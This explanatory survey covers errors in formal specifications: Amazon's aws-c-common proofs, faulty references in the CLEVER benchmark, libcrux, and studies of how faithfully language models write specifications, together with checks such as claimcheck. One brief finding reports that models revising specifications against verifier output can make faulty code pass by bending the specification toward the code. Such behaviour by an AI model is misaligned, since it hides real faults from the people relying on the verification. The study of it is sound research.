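Amazon uses 169 short proofs to verify aws-c-common, a C library that many of its security-related libraries depend on. Each proof is itself a C program that sets up arbitrary inputs within some limits, calls a library function and checks assertions about the result. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting the proofs to other tools, all 169 to SeaHorn and 153 to KLEE. Their paper, *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), reports errors in the specifications but no new bugs in the library.

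One error was in the condition that defines a valid memory buffer. A buffer has a capacity and a length, which is how much of the capacity is in use. The condition required memory only for the length, when it should have required memory for the full capacity, so it accepted a buffer with capacity 16, length 0 and no memory. Amazon's proofs never reached this case because their other conditions guaranteed that the buffer had memory. Priya and colleagues found the error after they allowed memory requests to fail. In response to their report, Amazon reviewed all its proofs of this kind and found numerous other issues.

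Another proof was about a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the product is too large. The assertion tested whether the sum was too large instead. A correct function would fail this check for 2 and 2⁶³, because their product is too large but their sum is not. Nobody noticed because the proof was restricted, to save time, to cases where the first number is 0 or the largest possible value, and in those cases the assertion holds whenever the function reports an error.

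Amazon fixed the assertion by having it compare the function's result with an overflow test built into the model checker. But when Amazon compiles the library for verification, the function becomes a call to that same test, so the proof compares the test with itself and checks none of the code that users run.

The claim that the library had no new bugs needs a qualification, because one of the errors Priya and colleagues list is in a function that the library's production code also uses. The function checks whether a block of memory contains only zeros, but it reads memory in a way that C leaves undefined, so it can return false for a block full of zeros. The researchers do not know whether this happens in practice. Amazon's own proofs could not have found this error, because they replace the function with a version made for the model checker.

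At least three of the errors had been in place for two years or more. One was an assertion that could never run, because its condition required a position to be both below and above the same range. A coverage report had shown that the line never ran, but apparently nobody acted on it. Such reports also list lines that are unreachable for harmless reasons, so a line that never runs is easy to dismiss.

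### Half the reference specifications in a benchmark

Sosso and colleagues found 80 faulty reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark. CLEVER asks AI systems to write a specification in the proof language Lean from an English description, then write a program and prove it correct. Its 161 problems come from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

Sosso and colleagues used three AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent wrote its own specification for a problem and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. When it could not, it had to explain why, with an argument or a counterexample. It could flag a specification as erroneous if it contradicted the description or the test cases, or report that the two specifications reflected different but defensible readings.

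The count of 80 faulty references includes any reference that Claude flagged in at least one of its three runs. One further problem has a faulty helper function, which brings the total to 81 entries. Claude flagged 73 of these in at least two runs, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi flagged 77 between them. GPT-5.4 also flagged eight references that the audit treats as sound, including five in cases where the audit found two defensible readings.

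The researchers inspected Claude's arguments, and CLEVER's creators, who also saw them, accepted every finding. Their agreement is good evidence that the flagged references are wrong, but much weaker evidence that the unflagged ones are right.

These were the four most common kinds of error.

| Kind of error | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | A rule for encrypting text shifts the letters in the wrong direction, so it decrypts |
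| "And" in place of "if … then" | 15 | The specification demands that two input lists have equal length, which no program can ensure |
| Missing brackets | 12 | A rule about an area no longer applies when one of the measurements is not zero |
| Missing constraint | 8 | The digits of a binary number never have to be 0 or 1 |

Misunderstanding the task was the largest single category, but 48 of the 80 references contained mistakes in using Lean. In the equal-length example, the specification should have been P → Q, where P is "the lists have equal length" and Q is the rule about the output. Instead it was P ∧ Q, which is false whenever the lists differ in length, whatever the program does.

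Missing brackets can have the opposite effect. Suppose an author wants to specify that the area is 0 if the width a is 0, and that the area always equals a × b. If the author writes a = 0 → area = 0 ∧ area = a × b, Lean parses everything after the arrow as the consequence, so the formula doesn't restrict the area if a is 5.

At least 13 of the 80 references are impossible to satisfy for some input, which trying to prove a program correct should have exposed. But CLEVER came with complete correctness proofs for only four of its 161 problems. One of those four also has a faulty reference, which a program can satisfy by always answering "false".

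Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the 81 faulty entries. For 34 of them, Claude produced a valid proof that a program met a faulty specification. It did so for 13 of the 17 entries whose errors seem to make the specification weaker, but only 21 of the other 64.

### Equivalent specifications can both be wrong

CLEVER accepts an AI system's specification only if it is proved equivalent to the reference specification. The proof does not show that either specification matches the author's intent. If the reference contains an error, an equivalent specification contains it too. Seven of the agents' specifications passed the equivalence test on faulty entries. Three of these reproduced the reference's error, and two used the same faulty helper function.

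The other two passed because of how CLEVER defines equivalence. If P(f, x) means that program f behaves as one specification requires on input x, and Q(f, x) means the same for the other, the theorem to prove is

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x)).

In words, every program that satisfies either specification on all inputs also satisfies the other on all inputs. If no program can satisfy either one on all inputs, both sides are false for every f and the theorem is true. Suppose P and Q both require the input list to be non-empty, but P requires the output to be in ascending order and Q requires it to be in descending order. No program can stop a user from entering an empty list, so P and Q count as equivalent although they require opposite orders.

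Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, with the theorem ∀f. ∀x. P(f, x) ↔ Q(f, x). This distinguishes the two sorting rules, because a program that returns [1, 2] for the input [2, 1] satisfies P on that input but violates Q. The comparison finds no difference if both specifications demand ascending order and both wrongly require a non-empty input. As an alternative, they suggest requiring a program that provably satisfies each specification, which catches that error. Neither method detects an error that both specifications share and that a program can satisfy, such as the encryption rule that shifts letters the wrong way.

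A failed equivalence proof is also ambiguous. One problem asks for a root of a polynomial. The reference specification accepts an approximate root, but every specification the agents wrote required an exact one, since the description doesn't mention approximation. The benchmark also requires the answer to be a fraction, so the literal reading can't be implemented for x³ + 2, which has no root that is a fraction.

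### Verified software in 2026

A dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, brought several faulty specifications to light in 2026. libcrux includes ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. One step of ML-KEM expands a number y of d bits by computing 3329 × y / 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest integer. With whole-number division, this means adding half the divisor first:

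⌊(3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), the formal specification added 1664 where it should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. The constant 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down, and is correct for the reverse step, which divides by 3329. For d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832, but the standard gives 0.

In its post, Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error by saying that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for d = 1, 4, 5, 10 and 11. They disagree on every input for the first four values, but for d = 11 the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs. For example, when y = 0, 1664 / 2048 rounds down to 0, which is correct.

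The ML-KEM specification also left out a conversion during encryption, so it added two polynomials in incompatible representations. In both cases the program was correct despite the error in its specification. Checking the connecting proofs would have revealed the mismatch, but the project's build accepted them without checking.

Symbolic Software was in open conflict with Cryspen when it published this, but anyone can check the arithmetic. On the same day Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found bugs in libcrux's verified code. He also reported that the developers of HACL*, an older verified library, had twice in nine years found specification errors that required changes to code and proofs. Bugs in the unverified parts were more common.

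In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026), of Symbolic Software, later counted 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Four were in specifications or proofs. The other nine were in unverified code, including the one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes another case from 2026, in which a missing specification did leave a flaw in a verified program. A researcher tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with many unusual inputs. The proved properties held, but the tests exposed a way to make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out, and a memory error in Lean's own runtime.

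Such errors can also put money at risk. Goldweber and colleagues cite a verified smart contract that the lending service Notional Finance was already using when it discovered, in January 2022, that the contract allowed double spending. The proof had passed despite this flaw because part of the specification was vacuous.

### From bug counts to error rates

None of these audits measured how often specialists make specification errors. People looking for bugs picked the systems, decided how long to search and reported what they found. A search that finds nothing is also less likely to be published. Ten bugs in six systems therefore doesn't give an error rate. Even in a random sample, bugs per system would be hard to interpret because some specifications are much longer than others.

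The number of defects found also depends on the search method. According to Sosso and colleagues, an earlier audit of CLEVER, which tested its specifications on generated inputs, flagged 18 of the 161 entries as defective. Their own audit flagged 80 references in the same benchmark.

*Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software repositories, shows roughly how many specification defects one search can miss. Two AI agents found 38 defects in 9 of its 43 repositories, and people confirmed each by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 and Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If the agents had searched independently and every defect had been equally easy to find, the total would be 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, with only about two not yet found.

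The true number is probably higher, because similar agents are likely to overlook the same defects. The method can also miss specifications that are too weak. To record a defect, an agent had to prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, contradicted another one or rejected the original program, and a specification can be too weak without doing any of these.

A postcondition that is too strong normally makes the proof fail, so the specification errors left in published verified software should mostly be postconditions that are too weak. IronSpec's sanity check and mutation testing look mainly for this kind of error. CLEVER's reference specifications had rarely been tested by a proof, which helps explain why so many were impossible to satisfy.

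CLEVER comes closest to giving an error rate, because the audit covered every problem in the benchmark and found errors in half of the reference specifications. But these specifications were for short programming exercises, not safety-critical systems, and there were hardly any proofs to test them.

Auditors could estimate how many errors they miss by having someone else plant known errors in real specifications before the audit. Goldweber and colleagues planted bugs in small specifications and caught all of them with spec-testing proofs, but they wrote both the bugs and the tests themselves.

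## How often specifications written by language models match the requirement

A language model usually reads existing code before drafting a specification for it, so a fault in the code can end up in the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro a set of programming-contest problems, each with a C program written by a person, without saying whether the program was correct. The models wrote specifications in ACSL, a language for preconditions and postconditions of C functions. Frama-C, a verifier for C, then tried to prove that each program met its specification.

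Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were faulty. For these, the proof should fail if the specification is faithful, because the specification requires something the program doesn't do. But a failed proof doesn't show that the specification is faithful, since the proof will also fail if the specification has an unrelated mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore sorted the specifications into classes.

### Specifications that endorse the fault

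One of the problems asks for the number of cells in a diamond of order n. The diamond of order 1 is a single cell, and each later order adds every cell that shares a side with the previous diamond. Orders 1, 2 and 3 have 1, 5 and 13 cells, which fits the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only a correct program that computed this formula, it wrote the same formula as the postcondition, and the proof succeeded.

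Suppose the programmer had typed a plus instead of the minus, so that the program returns 2n(n + 1) + 1. When n is 1, it counts five cells in a diamond that has one. A model that again copies the formula will copy the plus too, and the proof will still succeed. The table gives an invented example of each class of postcondition for this faulty program.

| Class | Postcondition | Proof | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
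| Correct | result = r(n), where r(1) = 1 and r(n) = r(n − 1) + 4(n − 1) | Fails | It follows the requirement, so it exposes the fault |
| Wrong | result = n² | Fails | It would reject a correct program too |
| Misled | result = 2n(n + 1) + 1 | Succeeds | It repeats the program's fault |
| Weak | result ≥ 1 | Succeeds | It excludes too little to expose the fault |

These are the results for the 903 faulty programs.

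| Outcome | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26% | 25% | 24% |
| Wrong | 17% | 11% | 12% |
| Misled | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Weak | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Could not be classified | 34% | 9% | 13% |
| Not valid ACSL | 19% | 46% | 43% |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the programs. GPT-5.5 wrote far more valid ACSL than the other two, but the study could confirm hardly any more of its specifications as faithful.

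Only 4% to 9% of the faulty programs passed verification, but few of the 500 correct programs passed either: 25% with GPT-5.5's specifications, 15% with GPT-5.4-mini's and 16% with DeepSeek's. If half of all submitted programs were correct, about 13% of those that passed with GPT-5.5's specifications would be faulty, as would about 39% of those that passed with GPT-5.4-mini's.

### How far to trust the classes

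Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications automatically by turning them into run-time checks and running each program on up to 40 tests from the contest. If the proof had failed, a specification counted as correct when it flagged more than 40% of the runs in which the program gave a wrong answer. It didn't have to accept the right answers, so a postcondition that rejects every output could count as correct.

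The automatic method also missed some correct specifications. GPT-5.5 often wrote specifications that were too complicated for the run-time checks. When people examined 50 of its specifications, they judged 15 to be correct, while the automatic method had found only 7. Its true rate of correct specifications may therefore be well above 26%. All three models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off, which may have lowered their accuracy.

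The automatic split between misled and weak specifications is puzzling because it relies partly on run-time violations, and a program that provably meets a postcondition can't violate it in a test. Any violation must come from something else, such as a precondition that excludes the test input. The manual check still supports the overall pattern. Across the three models, people labelled 48 specifications misled and 27 weak, so copying the fault seems more common than requiring too little.

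### Why a higher proof rate can be a bad sign

For correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications led to a proof 37% of the time when it saw only the code, 25% when it also saw the requirement, and 10% when it saw the requirement and only the first line of the function. In the diamond problem, GPT-5.5 followed the English requirement and defined the count step by step. That specification is arguably more faithful, but proving that it agrees with the program's formula takes induction, which Frama-C's automatic provers could not do. A developer who chose the method with the most successful proofs would therefore choose the one that does not show the model the requirement.

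Wang and colleagues had the models first write the expected conditions from the requirement alone, then revise the full specification in response to the verifier's output. Across the three models, this raised the share of faulty programs with a faithful specification from 25% to 29%. But for GPT-5.5, the revision step lowered the share slightly, from 28.4% to 27.8%. When the code is wrong, a model can remove a verification failure by bringing the specification closer to the code.

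They also compared their method with HoarePrompt, in which a model describes in English what the program has computed at each point and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones. Wang and colleagues report that formal specifications did worse than guessing at this task. But their score counts a faulty program as accepted whenever its specification was not in the "correct" class, even if the proof failed. If a program counts as accepted only when its proof succeeds, the formal method with GPT-5.5 accepted 25% of the correct programs and 4% of the faulty ones.

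### Soundness and completeness in Rocq

Each of the faulty programs tests whether a specification catches one particular fault. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, instead tested specifications against many inputs and outputs. Six models received a description and a correct program for each of the 164 HumanEval exercises and wrote specifications in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean.

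To test soundness, Yang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro try to prove that each specification accepts known correct results, an average of about 756 per exercise. For a function that adds two numbers, it might prove that the specification accepts 5 as the output for 2 and 3. To test completeness, they altered the correct programs to get ten wrong results per exercise, such as −1 for 2 and 3 when the plus is replaced with a minus. If Gemini could prove that a specification accepts a wrong result, the specification was too weak.

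The table shows the three best models and a set of specifications that the researchers wrote themselves.

| Author of the specifications | Compiles | Accepts the first correct result | Accepts all correct results | Also passes the completeness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 61% | 28% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 46% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 45% | 15% | 15% |
| Researchers | – | 76% | 30% | 30% |

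The last row suggests that the fall from 78% to 28% does not reflect a high rate of wrong specifications. The researchers had years of experience with theorem proving, spent several person-weeks on their specifications and reviewed one another's work. Yet only 30% of their specifications passed, probably because Gemini often failed to find a proof that exists. Of Gemini's specifications that compiled, 36% passed every test, a larger share than the researchers', although those that compiled may have been for the easier exercises.

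For all six models, every specification that accepted all the correct results also passed the completeness test, which checked whether it accepted wrong ones. This is mildly encouraging, but the test was lenient. Gemini attempted a proof only if it first judged that the specification accepted the wrong result, so a weak specification would pass if Gemini misjudged it.

### When the testing software fails

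Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 350 tasks in Lean, 189 from the benchmark VERINA and 161 from CLEVER. Across four set-ups with different prompts and repair steps, Lean accepted the form of the specification in 85% to 96% of the VERINA tasks and 69% to 90% of the CLEVER tasks.

Nair and colleagues then tested the VERINA specifications for soundness and completeness by checking whether each postcondition accepted a list of correct outputs and rejected a list of wrong ones. In the best set-up, 173 of the 189 specifications compiled and 95 passed both tests. In another, 173 compiled but none passed, because of a fault in the testing software, which reported an error for all 165 specifications it recorded as failing. Over all four set-ups, 357 of the 469 recorded failures came with such errors, and for the other 112, Nair and colleagues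 had too little evidence to say that the specification was wrong. In one task, to sort a list and remove duplicates, the model's specification appears to be right, but it scored zero on both tests because the software couldn't evaluate its conditions. The drop from 173 to 95 therefore doesn't measure how many specifications were wrong.

Tests of the postcondition would miss one kind of error even if they worked. Nair and colleagues show this with specifications they wrote by hand for the requirement "for any integer x, return any integer y greater than x".

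| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | y > x | All | All | All |
| None | y ≥ x | All | Half | All |
| None | y = x + 1 | Half | All | All |
| x > 0 | y > x | All | All | A third |
| False | y > x | All | All | None |

The last specification gets full marks for soundness and completeness, but no input satisfies its precondition, so every program meets it. Nobody has measured how often models write unsatisfiable preconditions.

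Nair and colleagues also searched for proofs that the model's specifications were equivalent to the benchmark's references, and found none for CLEVER. One task was to add x and y. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification required the result to equal x + y. The reference, as printed, requires that some number r exists such that, if the program returns r, then r − x − y = 0. Nair and colleagues read this as the same condition and attributed the missing proof to the limits of the search. But any number r that the program doesn't return satisfies the reference's condition, so the reference accepts every program, and a correct specification can't be equivalent to it.

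### From English sentences to LTL

Models do better when they translate one sentence at a time and have no code to copy. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate each of 15 requirements from published requirements documents into LTL five times, then judged the 450 formulas by hand.

| Model | Right at the first try | At least one right in five tries |
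|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 87% |

The second column matters less in practice, because somebody would have to recognise the right formula among the five.

Success depended more on the sentence than on the model. For two requirements all 30 formulas were right, while for another only 5 were. That one allows operators to override an automatic mode except under two conditions, EMCON and HERO. GPT-5 mini wrote

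G((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override),

where *override* means that the system permits an override. The formula grants permission in the ordinary case and leaves out the prohibition, which is presumably the reason for having the requirement. It accepts {auto, emcon, override}, …, where the system permits an override under EMCON the whole time. Part of what is missing is G((emcon ∨ hero) → ¬override). The second-worst requirement, with 8 right formulas out of 30, states that only the person who started a call may talk and that everybody else may only listen. Many of the formulas covered only the talker or only the listeners.

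The hand marking was too strict in some respects. Newcomb and Ochoa counted negatively phrased propositions as errors, although the phrasing doesn't change what a formula requires. The marking may also have been too generous in at least one case. All 30 answers for one requirement were marked right, including GPT-5.2's formula (f ∨ ¬a) → X e. This formula lacks the operator G ("always"), so it constrains only the first two states. Unless the requirement applies only at start-up, the graders overlooked an error.

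### Requirements from real spacecraft

Industrial sentences are harder to translate, although the published tests used older models. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 76 requirements for software that turns a satellite towards the sun. The model translated 27 correctly on its own and 46 with nl2spec, a 2023 tool that has the model match phrases of the sentence to parts of the formula. In an earlier test on 112 spacecraft requirements (*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*), nl2spec with GPT-4o got 56% right, compared with about 90% on the short sentences of academic benchmarks.

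Translation is difficult partly because the sentence doesn't contain everything the translator needs. "The sun is detected" has to become a particular variable in the satellite's software, and only the interface tables give its name. Ma and colleagues built a dictionary from those tables and a set of sentence templates. GPT-4o got 67 of the 76 right with both, 53 without the dictionary, and 41 without the templates. A dictionary can also contain errors, and an error in one entry would spread to every formula that uses it. One entry stands for the condition that the satellite has turned slowly enough for 44.8 seconds. Ma and colleagues' text translates this as a counter being greater than 44.8, but their illustration of the same entry has the counter less than or equal to 44.8.

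Benchmarks can overstate how accurate translation is if they don't check whether the propositions in a specification correspond to anything in a real system. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks, which test the logical structure but not this correspondence. *GinSign* (2025) reports that two earlier translators got 95% to 100% of the structures right. One of them, Lang2LTL, also tries to link the propositions to a given system, and its accuracy fell to 74%, 59% and 39% in three test environments when the scoring included those links.

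Valid syntax is an equally poor guide to meaning. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), like several of these studies, counts a formula as correct only if it is equivalent to the answer key. The translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced valid syntax 93.7% of the time but an equivalent formula only 27.8% of the time. In *LTLGuard* (2026), grammar rules and worked examples raised the small model Mistral-7B's rate of valid syntax from 10% to 93%, but raised its rate of correct meaning only from 7% to 39%.

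Some of the apparent errors in such studies may belong to the key. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* presents a requirement on a navigation system with two modules as one that GPT-4o got wrong. While the system uses both modules, its input must be a weighted average of their readings, unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. With shorter names, the two formulas are

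- GPT-4o: G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)
- Answer key: G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))

Suppose the system uses both modules and the average throughout, and the GPS signal never returns, giving the trace {dual, average}, …. This doesn't violate the requirement, and GPT-4o's formula accepts it. The formula in the answer key rejects it, because U, the strong until, requires one of the two exceptions to happen eventually. The experts who wrote the key confused U with the weak until, and at least on this trace, the answer they marked wrong is closer to the English.

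### Whether models make the same errors as people

Like people, the models sometimes leave out temporal operators. One of the spacecraft requirements is that in a certain mode, the output "will be set" to one of four values. GPT-4o's formula requires this immediately, while the answer key allows a delay, so by that key the formula lacks an "eventually". The formula for the manual override specifies when something is allowed but omits that it is forbidden otherwise, which resembles a misreading of conditionals that practitioners also make.

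The proportions seem to differ, however. In *Little Tricky Logic*, the first study by Greenman and colleagues, a missing "always" was the most common error when people wrote formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 18 formulas in which the models left out an expected temporal operator of any kind. More often, the models omitted part of the requirement (32 formulas) or defined a proposition badly (29), for instance by packing several conditions into one. People in the LTL studies had little opportunity for either error, because they translated short sentences about lights and were given the lights' names.

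Models also make errors that a compiler catches. Yang and colleagues' three best models wrote 156 specifications that didn't compile. Of these, 45% mixed up types, such as two kinds of whole number that Rocq keeps apart, and 22% didn't load a library they needed. These errors waste time but can't lead to a false proof.

On their first attempts, the models in Newcomb and Ochoa's study got between 17% and 37% of formulas wrong, depending on the model, and the researchers tested in Greenman and colleagues' study got 28% wrong. These rates can't be compared because the sentences were different, only the models had to invent their own propositions, and the graders applied different rules. No known study has given the same English requirements to people and models, had both write LTL, and marked the answers in the same way. Reusing Greenman and colleagues' questions for such a study would be a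 problem because they have been public since 2022 and may be in a model's training data.

Yang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of people and models, because their researchers and models wrote Rocq specifications for the same exercises. The researchers' specifications passed all tests for 50 exercises. Taking the best specification from any of the six models for each exercise gave 59. Both groups succeeded on only 29 exercises, and just one group succeeded on another 51. But a specification could fail because Gemini didn't find a proof, so these results don't show how many specifications were wrong. The conditions were also unequal, because the researchers had reviewed each other's work and the models had not revised theirs.

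The spacecraft studies could have provided a better comparison, but neither reports a human error rate. In both, experts translated the requirements independently, then discussed their differences and settled on a key. Comparing each expert's first draft with the final key would have given a human error rate for the same sentences that the models translated.

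## Checking a machine-written specification against what a person meant

Reading a formula without help is an unreliable way to check it. In *STL*, participants judged only 45% of specifications correctly. Models also get many specifications wrong, so researchers have looked for checks that demand less of the reader. Some checks automatically compare the specification with the written requirement, while in others the requirement's author answers questions about concrete cases.

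### Translating the specification back

The simplest automatic check is to give a model the requirement and the specification and ask whether they match. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, argue that including the requirement biases how the model interprets the specification. For example, a model given a requirement to sort a list tends to interpret the specification as being about sorting too. Their tool, also called claimcheck, uses two models. The first translates the specification into English without access to the requirement. The second compares that translation with the requirement, without access to the specification, and confirms or disputes the match.

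In one of their examples, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array a and return the result as c. The postcondition, written in Dafny, is

a[0..a.Length − 1] == c[..]

A range in Dafny includes its first index but excludes its last, so c contains everything except the last element of a. This was clear in the English translation, and the comparing model flagged that the element was missing from the wrong end of the array. Without the check, a program that removes the last element would have passed verification.

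Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a specification. Of these, 362 are Dafny contracts (preconditions and postconditions) for textbook programs, and the other 2,872 are competition mathematics problems in Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, a similar proof language. In 1,380 pairs, somebody deliberately altered one side so that it no longer matched the other. The remaining 1,854 pairs match, but the researchers rewrote the specification in 1,029 of them without changing its meaning, for instance by merging two postconditions into one with "and". They did this so that a checker couldn't score well just by detecting which specifications had been edited.

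| Language | Mismatches detected | False alarms on matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 94.5% | 8.3% |
| Lean | 88.4% | 12.6% |
| Rocq | 98.2% | 22.2% |
| Isabelle | 91–100% | 8–17% |

Some of these rates follow from published averages, which give only a range for Isabelle.

Hiding the requirement from the translating model seems to improve detection. When the model could read the requirement, detection fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, as one would expect if the model had started to repeat the requirement.

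The comparison with a single model that reads both sides is less clear. Amster and colleagues gave that model the same list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches that claimcheck uses. Claimcheck scored 4.2 to 6.0 points higher on the average of mismatches detected and matching pairs accepted, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. On Lean, false alarms fell from about 30% to 13%, but claimcheck missed 11.6% of the mismatches, compared with 4.1% for the single model. The single model might be the better choice for a safety project, where a false alarm takes somebody a few minutes to check but a missed mismatch may never be found.

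The advantage may also disappear as models improve. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the single model with hints scored within a point of a version of claimcheck whose judge also reads the specification.

### Errors that translating back can miss

Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones. In 92% of the mismatched Isabelle pairs and 83% of the Rocq pairs, the specification is the negation of the correct one. A model translating a safety requirement is more likely to omit a deadline than to negate the requirement.

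Amster and colleagues cite an earlier test on more realistic errors, for a system called Mathesis. A model had written the Lean statements, and people had labelled them as right or wrong. Checking the statements by translating them back scored 0.65 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Having a model read the original and the Lean statement together scored 0.85. Mathesis used one older model, DeepSeek-V3, throughout, so newer models might do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that claimcheck's rates hold for errors that models make by themselves.

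The benchmark contains no temporal logic, where an English translation can hide an error. A model might translate stop U reset as "the machine stays stopped until someone presses reset". This matches a requirement with the same wording, even if its author meant the weak until, which allows reset never to be pressed. To reveal the error, the translation would have to add that someone must eventually press reset.

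Newcomb and Ochoa propose giving non-experts an English explanation of each generated LTL formula, along with a timeline picture. But in Kaufman and Murali's experiment on Python assertions, participants judged 54.3% of assertions correctly when the explanation left out a condition and 62.7% when there was no explanation. An English explanation of an LTL formula could mislead an engineer in the same way if it left out a condition.

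### Writing the specification twice

Another automatic check is to have a model write many specifications for the same requirement and choose the most common meaning. This works if the model's mistakes are independent, because the wrong formulas would then differ from each other while the right ones agreed. If the mistakes are correlated, many specifications share the same wrong meaning, and the check can choose it.

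Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, give an example. A function must return the largest index at which a list's element is smaller than the element before it, or −1 if there is no such index. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] the answer is 1, counting from zero, because 0 is smaller than 6. The researchers had the model Qwen3.6-Flash write 30 specifications. Five had the right meaning, but eight shared the same mistake. With r as the result, the two meanings are

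- Right: (r = −1 and no such index exists) or (r is the largest such index)
- Wrong: r = −1 or (r is the largest such index)

The wrong version accepts −1 for every list. A vote selects it by 8 to 5, and a faulty program that never reads index 1 then passes the check, even though it returns −1 for the list above. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because at the same rates 300 candidates would give about 80 votes for the wrong version and 50 for the right one.

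Dai and colleagues try to break up such shared mistakes by making the model express the requirement in two artificial languages. They call these "contrapuntal", after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. Their program builds the languages as follows:

1. It takes ten specifications that the model has already written for the task and cuts their formulas into fragments.
2. It turns the fragments into the building blocks of two languages, using a solver to choose different cuts for each. For example, one language might have a single block for "r marks a drop, and …", while the other has separate blocks for "and" and "r marks a drop".
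3. It has the model write ten specifications in each language.
4. It accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

A formula has a different structure in each language, so the model can't reproduce a mistake by repeating the same structure. In the list example, this method accepted specifications with the right meaning.

Dai and colleagues compared the method with voting and with a round-trip check. In the round trip, a model translates a specification into English and back into logic, and a solver tests whether the result is equivalent to the original. They used programming exercises from HumanEval+ and harder contest problems from LiveCodeBench. For each method, the table shows the share of accepted specifications that allowed every recorded correct output and exposed every faulty program in the test set.

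| Benchmark and model | No check | Round trip | Vote | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 18% | 24% | 36% | 44% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash | 35% | 54% | 59% | 68% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 42% | 71% | 63% | 69% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 9% | 11% | 26% | 50% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash | 20% | 33% | 44% | 56% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 28% | 41% | 58% | 64% |

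The two languages gave the best result in five of the six rows, but between 31% and 56% of the specifications they accepted still failed the test. Some of these may be correct, because a specification also failed if the solver ran out of time.

The method accepted at least one specification for only 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. Accepting none was often correct, because the model's initial specifications included a correct one for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks.

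Using two different languages made errors less correlated, though only slightly on HumanEval+, the easier benchmark. When two HumanEval+ specifications were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time if the model wrote both in ordinary logic, and 21.9% of the time if it wrote them in the two different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. The specifications in both languages come from the same initial specifications, and in most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of the initial ones was right.

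Disagreement between the languages can also reveal a gap in the requirement. One task is to check whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but the requirement doesn't cover the case where the word to be rotated is empty. Among the 30 ordinary specifications, 13 required the answer "true" for an empty word and two required "false". In one of the two artificial languages, eight out of ten required "false", while all ten in the other required "true". Voting would have picked an answer without alerting the user to the gap, whereas comparing the two languages produced a specific question to ask the user.

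### Approving examples

Tools can ask the author such questions directly. TiCoder, which clarified whether shared list elements may repeat, chooses its questions by running candidate programs on possible tests. It gives priority to tests that about half of the programs pass, because either answer from the author eliminates many programs.

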